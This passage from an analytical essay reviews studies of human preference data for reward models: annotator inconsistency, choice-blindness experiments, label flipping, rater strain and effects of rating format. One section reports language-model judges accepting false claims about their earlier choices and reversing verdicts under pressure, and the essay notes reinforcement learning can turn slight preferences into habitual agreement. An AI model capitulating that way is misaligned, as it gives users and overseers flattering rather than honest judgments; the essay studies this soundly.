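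The 19.9% is more credible, but it also includes pairs whose answers weren't identical. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 547 consistent pairs did, so we can't calculate how often people changed their score for the same text. Some repeats may also have come at different points in a conversation, where the same text can deserve a different score. For example, "You're welcome" deserves a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

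### Reading minds from 44 contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the instrument and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers classified the scores for the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain such a large difference. They classified scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. The annotator may have found the reply balanced one time and evasive the other. In one case of instrument failure, an annotator gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.

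The researchers selected these 44 cases, 6% of the 683 similar pairs, because they were inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ordinary ratings. The classification also depended partly on the content. A coder who assumes that nobody can have a preference about a greeting will classify every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude, even though an annotator who misused the slider would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking.

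### Three pairs of equivalent requests

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests, each pair scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to score one request as more harmful, such as a request for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. The 35.7% figure still counts every difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. According to their breakdown, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations come from people who scored the worse request higher, as expected.

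The three equivalent pairs give a better test:

| Request | Average scores for the two wordings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, but the averages hardly differ because scores moved in both directions. A developer with 90 raters could average these changes away, but with a single rater per item they would stay in the data. For the reactor, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and adding raters would only make the estimate of that shift more precise.

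The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One is about how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other is about how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater without technical knowledge could take the second for an engineering question. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, graded from benign to harmful, and kept at most two of the 11. If the reactor requests are two such versions, they were meant to differ in harm, though probably not by 100 points.

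Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded requests. The wording significantly affected scores for one pair (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. The sample is too small to establish how common the effect is.

### The harm verdicts that flipped

The paper's most consequential finding is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

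inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance of equally many of her scores drawn at random.

This ratio measures how widely a person's scores vary across different requests, not whether she would give the same scores again. Suppose two raters have the same overall variance. One scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of seriousness, and the other scores all five 90. The first rater has the higher ratio, even if she would give the same scores next week.

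People with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Another possibility is that strict raters score nearly everything in a harmful theme close to 100, which leaves little room for variation.

To see how this affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from people with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from those with high ratios changed 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum, 28 of 150. If so, removing the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Many of these requests were borderline, so a panel of stricter raters would reverse some verdicts regardless of why they were strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether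 filtering annotators improves a reward model.

### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

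| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the other 24 judgments may be ties rather than reversals. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few judgments it could be due to chance. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, which made consistent judgments more likely.

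A repeat rate of 68% can arise in different ways. If an annotator's choice matches her lasting preference with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, she makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. She might instead have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Collecting more judgments would reveal a preference on every pair in the first case, but on only 36% of pairs in the second.

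The repeat rate also helps interpret the experiments that compared rating with ranking. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time, compared with 68% here when annotators used the same format twice. The two studies counted ties differently and used different people and answers, so the 8-point gap doesn't measure the effect of format. But the rates are close enough to suggest that much of the disagreement between formats could occur even if the format stayed the same.

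### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices, to learn more than they can from the choices alone. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used choice blindness, a technique from psychology, to test how far such explanations can be trusted. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

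Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or which had been A or B.

Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Language models, with some human checking, then sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

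| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page showed her the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it for "specific and accurate information".

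At least a fifth of the explanations therefore gave reasons for an answer the person had rejected. People can evidently write a sincere-sounding reason from the text in front of them, so a reason written after a choice is weak evidence of what caused it. Eleven people noticed at least one swap during the task, and nine others described the swaps only in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have noticed earlier and said nothing, or worked it out when asked.

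The experiment provides much less evidence about the original choice, because the swap came afterwards. Wu did not ask people to compare the same answers again, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed isn't an error rate for preference data. In ordinary annotation, the developer records the original choice and nobody swaps it. Some participants evidently remembered what they had chosen. Of the specific explanations given for unnoticed swaps, 69 described the original choice and 42 described the substituted answer.

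### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other answer

Wu also tried this on 15 language models from 2025 or earlier. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked why it preferred that one. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

Unlike the human participants, the models still had both answers and their own earlier reply in the conversation, so they could check the claim. When Wu let them first reply with only a letter and no reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still detected nearly every false claim.

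Pressure had a much larger effect. When the message, without misstating the model's choice, said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time, much as Sharma and colleagues' assistants did when a user asked if they were sure. An AI judge that issues a single verdict never receives such a message, so these results mainly apply to systems in which judges discuss their verdicts with users or other models.

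### Flipping labels on purpose

To test how unstable judgments might affect a reward model, Wu reversed the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's data. Wu then trained two models on the altered data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and measured their accuracy on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Wu also measured the margin, defined as the average score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

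A sigmoid curve fitted to the results implies that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are. Accuracy was far less sensitive. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts most of this. If annotators prefer A with probability p and a fraction f of the labels is flipped at random, the data show a preference for A of

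p′ = f + (1 − 2f)p.

For a pair where 95% of annotators prefer answer A, flipping 16.3% of labels lowers the apparent agreement to 80%. The score gap roughly halves, from 2.94 to 1.41, but A still scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures. The smaller gap may not be a serious loss either, because if every gap halved, the developer could restore the original effect by doubling β, the strength with which training pursues reward.

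Changing which answer scores higher does more damage. When 10% of the labels were flipped, DeBERTa ranked the two answers differently from the model trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs. When 30% were flipped, it did so in 20%. Two models trained on the same original labels would also disagree on some pairs, so flipping didn't cause all of these changes.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared when half were flipped. The models trained on flipped labels still gave their chosen answers higher scores when there were more answers to choose from. This rise isn't evidence that the answers are improving, because under any scoring rule the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of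 two.

Close pairs appeared to matter most. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the models lost nearly all their signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. But an undecided annotator who picks at random would get only about half of the close pairs wrong, which would remove the signal from those pairs instead of reversing it as the experiment did.

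Flipping labels also made length more important. Wu reports that the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. At 50%, the order of the scores still followed length, but the scores differed very little. A model can't learn to prefer long answers from labels when half of them are flipped, so this remaining tendency is a learning artifact.

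Wu's experiment measures the effect of adding errors to labels that came from people and presumably already contained some from inconsistency, so its results don't directly apply to human inconsistency. If each choice in the three-day test was 80% reliable, 20% of such labels would be wrong. That rate lies between the two halving points, but those points count only the added errors.

### Raters under strain

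Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgments, but errors that many annotators share don't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress may push many annotators in the same direction. They suspect that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation.

Suppose strained raters supply a fraction f of the judgments, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by δ. The overall preference then shifts by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the gap. With β = 10, training would multiply the odds of the validating answer by e^1.2, or 3.3.

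Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, so a large workforce can provide less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data from raters, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who repeatedly see violent or abusive material. One of their five predictions is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to such material, but testing it requires companies' private records. Their planned pilot study would measure emotional language in the outputs of three versions of one public model. They note that it could test their measurements but not whether the raters' state had any effect. To test that,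 they suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions.

### Which judgments people repeat

People repeat their judgments most reliably when the case is clear. In PluriHarms, 89% of people gave similar scores to both harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, compared with 63% for the borderline questions about app security. Scores near zero can't fall much further, which probably exaggerates the difference. The three-day test suggests the same pattern, although people failed to repeat even a "much better" preference about a quarter of the time.

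Annotators' answers are less stable on close calls, whether they have no preference or weigh competing qualities differently each time. There is less evidence that their answers to questions about values are especially unstable. Of the 44 contradictions Ghafouri and colleagues reported, four involved such questions and 26 involved pleasantries or factual questions, but these counts don't show how often people contradicted themselves on each kind. Political surveys provide some evidence of this instability, since Converse's respondents often changed their answers when asked again, but Achen's objection about vague questions applies here too. Judgments about political neutrality or emotional support probably change often too, but no one has yet compared how often annotators repeat them with how often they repeat ordinary judgments of quality.

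Developers could collect this evidence fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. If developers included clear, close and value-laden items among the repeats, they could see which kinds of judgment are unstable. Repeating the unstable items several times would then help distinguish weak preferences from guesses, because an annotator with a weak preference would lean consistently toward one answer.

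## How much of the learned reward comes from the way people were asked

A pattern in a reward model's scores can come from the answers annotators saw, from the way the developer asked about them, or from training. Most experiments so far isolate one of these sources. AI judges switched to assertive rewrites far more often when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. The judges and answers were the same, so the difference must come from how the judges were asked. The scores from WebGPT's reward model tracked length closely although its annotators only slightly favored longer answers, which points to training. Reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference for agreement into habitual agreement, even if the reward model copied the judges exactly.

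These results can't be added together because they come from different answers, judges and models. Two studies get closer to a breakdown by dividing the preferences of people or of a reward model into named features.

### What the answers allow people to prefer

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. A dataset can only measure preferences about features that differ within its pairs. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, annotators' choices can't show whether they like politeness.

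To find those features, the researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair of answers.

At this stage a feature is just a number, so the researchers name it by showing GPT-5 five pairs in which the number is large and asking what distinguishes the answers. GPT-5 might reply "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't correlate with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass this test in an average dataset.

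The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The weight β describes how the feature relates to choices after allowing for length. It is still a correlation, since an answer with emojis may also differ from the other answer in other ways.

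Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For five of them, they report how well the features predict choices compared with a reward model trained on the same data. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766, so a handful of features per pair achieved about two-thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing. That share ranged from 93% for Chatbot Arena to 30% for Anthropic's 2022 data.

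A feature such as "refuses the request" predicts choices whether people dislike refusals in general, dislike the particular refusals they saw, or were answering a question that made refusals look bad. The two-thirds is therefore not the share of the reward that comes from the format. Some of the remaining third may be whether an answer suits its prompt, which the features can miss because the researchers compute them from the answers alone, so that third is not the share that reflects real values either.

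Most of the differences the method identifies have no detectable effect on choices. The 2025 preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?* lists 22 features for Chatbot Arena, but only seven had a statistically significant effect. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31.

Two of the datasets show how much depends on the answers people are given to judge. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that expressed diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. The researchers found these features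 without using anyone's judgments, so the contrast can't come from how people were asked to judge.

The choice of answers can also create a misleading preference. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or on the left. The low ratings probably reflect irrelevant advice rather than a lack of concern for the environment. For example, when someone asked for help building a website, one answer told her to consider the environmental impact of her online presence.

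A reward model trained on these pairs might mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to add pairs in which sustainability is relevant. A better rating scale or more annotators wouldn't prevent it.

### Liked in one dataset and disliked in another

Movva and colleagues also tested whether people prefer the same features across datasets. They used GPT-5-mini to label which answer had more of a given feature in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. People generally preferred direct answers with specific details, but several other features were preferred in some datasets and disfavored in others.

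Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in Anthropic's data. Reddit users favored answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavored them. An informal tone helped considerably on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it was the most disliked of the features compared.

Some of these reversals probably come from how people were asked. Chatbot Arena users voted against refusals, whereas answers that went along with violent or illegal requests fared worse in Anthropic's data. Anthropic had asked its red-teaming workers about harm, which partly explains this result, while Chatbot Arena's voters could reward whichever model did what they wanted.

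The other reversals are harder to attribute. A Reddit upvote differs from a paid comparison in format, but Reddit's readers, questions and answers are different too. People may also, without contradiction, want jokes in a forum thread but not from an assistant.

Whatever the cause, the reversals create a problem when developers combine datasets. Suppose informal answers win 60 of 100 comparisons in one dataset and 40 of 100 in another. In the combined data they win half, so the Bradley-Terry gap is zero and the reward model learns no preference, although each group had one. The model can do better only if the prompts contain information about which group's preference applies.

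People also disagree when they answer the same question in the same format. Community Alignment's annotators generally disliked paragraphs where a bulleted list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This was by far the most divisive feature in the dataset. A full breakdown of the reward would have to separate such differences in taste from the effects of the feedback format.

### Changing one feature at a time

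Correlations in existing datasets can't show whether a reward model responds to a feature or to something that accompanies it. So in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature: length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o produced 100 pairs for each feature, using RATE's method of rewriting an answer twice.

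Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 13%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the verdicts. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to favor the version with more of the feature, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavored it. The human average combines very different results for individual features, since people liked structure and disliked jargon.

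In a sample of the Skywork data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was structured, whereas the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. This gap is not evidence that training exaggerated people's preferences. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference exactly would give structure a score advantage of ln(65.5/34.5), or 0.64, so it would score the structured answer higher every time if two answers differed in nothing else. The new annotators also favored structure about as often as the reward models scored it higher.

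The answer with jargon won 54.4% of the relevant pairs in the Skywork sample. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models preferred the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, while the new annotators preferred it only 20.9% of the time. The reward models were thus closer to their training labels than to the judgments Bharadwaj and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that technical terms often come with expertise in ordinary answers, while GPT-4o had added the terms without the expertise. If so, the reward models learned a reasonable association that failed on unusual answers. But the two sets of labels also came from different people and different annotation tasks, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

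The study's human judgments were also collected in a particular format. Annotators saw the two answers together, chose one or declared a tie, and had to justify their choice in writing. The instructions told them to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses". Having to justify a choice may lead annotators to look for padding or jargon they would otherwise ignore. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, because the questions required expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about, and vagueness was one of the two features on which reward models did worst. Rating the answers one at a time might have produced a different standard, but any baseline has to use some format.

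The majority's choice is also an unreliable standard for some features. The researchers scored agreement among the three annotators as 1 if unanimous and 2/3 if split two to one. Three people choosing at random would average 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 75% (somewhat less if some votes were ties). Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. As a group, people did lean toward brevity, preferring the longer version only 33.7% of the time. But they agreed so little on individual pairs that even an excellent reward model would often disagree with the majority.

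To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on several hundred of these edited pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary ones. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

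| Feature | Agreement among annotators | Change in models' disagreement with the majority, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 71.9% | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | 80.7% | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The model always learns that the feature is bad, because the feature appears only in the rejected answer. This helps where people dislike the feature but can do harm where they like it, as with structure. The repair therefore teaches the model the researchers' view of a good answer, rather than recovering what the original annotators would have said in a different format.

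### The experiment that would divide the reward

To separate the sources of variation in people's judgments, the same people would have to judge the same pairs of answers in several formats, under several sets of instructions and on several occasions, which statisticians call a crossed design. Zhao and colleagues point out in their study of Chinese paintings that without this design, the effect of the annotation method is mixed up with differences between the annotators and between the items they judge.

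Educational researchers analyze such data with generalizability theory, which estimates how consistent a score would be under other, equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to AI ratings, distinguishes conditions that change the order of the items from those that raise or lower every score. A reward model trained on comparisons is affected only by changes in relative scores. If a form leads annotators to rate every answer one point higher, the gaps between answers stay the same.

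The following breakdown uses invented numbers to show what the experiment could reveal. Each judgment is a margin that measures how strongly the person favors answer A over answer B. The total variance of the margins is set to 100.

| Source of variation (invented numbers) | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between pairs that hold across people, formats, instructions and occasions | 40 |
| Lasting differences in taste between people | 20 |
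| Shifts that a format causes for everyone who judges a pair | 10 |
| Shifts that the instructions cause for everyone who judges a pair | 5 |
| Everything else, including changes from one occasion to the next | 25 |

If one person judges each pair, the format and the instructions account for 15 of the 100 units. Now suppose the developer averages the judgments of n people who all use the same form. Differences in taste and momentary changes shrink, but the effects that everyone shares do not:

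variance of the average = 40 + 10 + 5 + (20 + 25)/n.

With five people the total variance is 64, and the format and instructions account for 23% of it. With 100 people the total is 55.45, and their share is 27%. Hiring more annotators makes the average more precise but increases the share of the remaining variance that comes from the format and instructions. If the developer divided the 100 people evenly among two formats and two sets of instructions, the shifts shared by people given the same format or instructions would partly cancel. The variance from these shifts would fall from 15 to 7.5, or about 16% of the new total.

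The 10 units for format measure how much judgments depend on the format, not how much error they contain. If a rater sees a second answer and realizes that the first left out a dangerous side effect, the resulting shift counts as an effect of format, even though the judgment has improved.

To find out what training adds, researchers would then train a separate reward model on the judgments from each format, using the same starting model and formula. They would repeat the training with different random seeds, since two reward models trained on identical data differ somewhat. They would attribute a difference between formats to the way people were asked if it appeared in both the judgments and the reward models' scores, and to training if it appeared only in the scores.

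Such an experiment would be large but possible. With 200 pairs, 50 people, two formats, two sets of instructions and two occasions, it would need 80,000 judgments. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) collected the same number by asking 100 people which answer seemed more human and which they preferred in each of 400 pairs. Memory is a harder problem, because people who see the same pair eight times will start repeating their earlier answers. Spacing out the sessions and giving each person only some of the combinations would help. Researchers would also need to put choices and ratings on a common scale before they could compare margins across formats.

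No public dataset appears to have this design. *Too Good to Be Real?* varied the question but not the format or the occasion. Wang and colleagues varied the format, but in one sitting and under fixed guidelines. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants rated four replies to a request for advice individually, then ranked them in the same session. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* varied the occasion but not the format.

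The closest match in design is a dataset of expert judgments of Chinese paintings. Five experts for each of three kinds of painting both rated and compared the same paintings on the same five qualities, producing 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons. The dataset doesn't vary the instructions or repeat the task on another occasion, and its results for paintings may not carry over to chatbot answers.

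AI judges can repeat a task under many conditions without getting tired or remembering their earlier answers. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applied each of several scoring formats to 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, with GPT-4's scores as the reference. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimated variance components for two human and seven AI raters of the same 30 writers. Results for AI judges matter because so many developers now use them, but they don't show how much of the variation in human judgments comes from the way people were asked.

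Without the crossed data, any overall percentage for the share of a learned reward that comes from the asking would be a guess.

### Do judgments vary with the format, and systematically?

The argument that reward models contain artifacts of how people were asked has four premises: judgments vary with the format, the variation is systematic, reward models learn it, and it doesn't reflect something people value. The lack of a percentage doesn't settle whether the effect is real or important.

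AI judges changed their verdicts when researchers changed only the format or wording of the prompt. Gambling experiments show that people's judgments also depend on how they are asked, and the same is probably true when people judge AI answers. People's ratings of AI answers often conflict with their comparisons, but people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same, and no study has measured how often each happens on the same answers.

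The variation would be much less of a problem if it were random. Under random utility theory, variation is even informative, because a person has a distribution of preferences rather than a single fixed one, and a reward model should learn the balance among them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences but not for non-attitudes.

The reply also assumes that the developer samples the contexts fairly. Suppose a woman would pick A in 90% of direct comparisons but would rate it higher in only 60% of separate ratings. If the two formats are weighted equally, she favors A 75% of the time, a score gap of ln(75/25), or about 1.1. A developer who uses only direct comparisons will record 90% and a gap of about 2.2. Random utility theory can justify learning from the variation in a dataset, but it doesn't justify leaving out one of the two formats.

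Averaging over many judges has the same limitation, as the invented variances showed, and high agreement among judges doesn't rule out the problem. Agreement in NVIDIA's preference data started at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread or evenly balanced preferences. All the judges used the same form, so their agreement could reflect an effect of the form as easily as the quality of the answers.

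A more technical reply is that a better statistical model could absorb the effect. Developers could add terms for each annotator's reliability or for the difficulty of each item. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a non-attitude and a constructed preference need different treatment, which a single noise model wouldn't provide. There is also a simpler obstacle. Let r be the value of an answer apart from the format, and let h be what the format adds to its score:

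P(B preferred to A) = σ([r(B) + h(B)] − [r(A) + h(A)]).

If all the data come from one format, only the sum r + h affects the predictions. A model that attributes the whole gap to quality fits exactly as well as one that attributes half of it to the format, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

Data from a second format show how much the two formats differ, but not which is more accurate. Suppose the learned reward gap between two answers is 1.0 from comparisons and 0.4 from ratings. The formats differ by 0.6, but the true gap could be 1.0, 0.4 or something else. The developer needs a reason to trust one format more, such as a known right answer or the person's judgment after learning the outcome. Display order is an easier case, because there is no reason to think an answer is better for being on the left.

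The best evidence that format effects are systematic comes from experiments where researchers changed one thing and judgments moved in a consistent direction. One clear example is that AI judges prefer assertive rewrites in direct comparisons. There is less evidence of such effects when people judge AI answers, partly because few experiments have tested for them.

### Do reward models learn it, and does anyone want it?

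Reward models can learn a systematic pattern in the labels, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing one. They took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs that most strongly showed voters' dislike of refusals and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. In these pairs, one answer typically declined an unsafe request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training with the swapped labels raised this to 46.2%, with no significant loss in other areas. The experiment shows that a limited set of labels can change what a reward model favors, but it doesn't show that Chatbot Arena's format caused the dislike of refusals.

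It is less clear how often reward models learn effects of the format in particular. Bansal and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 suggest that they can. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on preferences, but their benchmark may not include the kinds of answers for which the two formats give different results. Wu argues that unstable labels can have effects that don't show up at all in the metrics developers usually monitor.

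The premise that people don't value the variation is the hardest to establish, because preferences can reasonably depend on context. A person can consistently want jokes on Reddit and plain instructions from a medical assistant. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of a French government site where visitors vote on pairs of AI answers, raises the same issue about speed. The delay before an answer appears shouldn't affect the votes if they are meant to measure the quality of the text, but visitors are right to mark down a slow model if the votes are meant to measure the quality of the service.

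Asking which format resembles actual use does not reliably settle such cases. Most users see one answer at a time, so by this criterion the effect of an assertive tone in a side-by-side display would count as an artifact. But the criterion would also wrongly favor an answer that omits a side effect, because a user who sees only that answer may never notice the omission, even though she would certainly want to know about the side effect.

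Asking the annotators would be a better test. Researchers could find pairs on which an annotator's rating and choice conflict, show her both answers and both judgments, and ask which judgment she stands by. If annotators usually kept choices that favored the more complete answer and withdrew those that favored the more assertive one, the effect of completeness would reflect a value and the effect of assertiveness would not. The researchers would have to show each annotator the full record, since Wu's participants often defended a choice they hadn't made. For factual claims, people have already partly answered the question by withdrawing their approval of the exaggerating shopping assistant once they learned the truth.

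These effects may matter less as developers increasingly train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid. An annotator's response to a rating scale can't affect those rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may become less important, but note that it is still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Someone also has to decide what the program should check, and a system can pass the checks without writing the answer people like best.

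*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports such a case from a competition in which systems research a topic and write an answer. One of a team's two systems covered fewer of the points in the rubric, but human assessors preferred it on 13 of 17 topics in the first batch of side-by-side comparisons. In the second batch they leaned toward the other system, though not significantly. The rubric may have left out something that readers value, or the side-by-side display may have favored a more polished answer. The organizers would have to ask the assessors again in another format to find out which.
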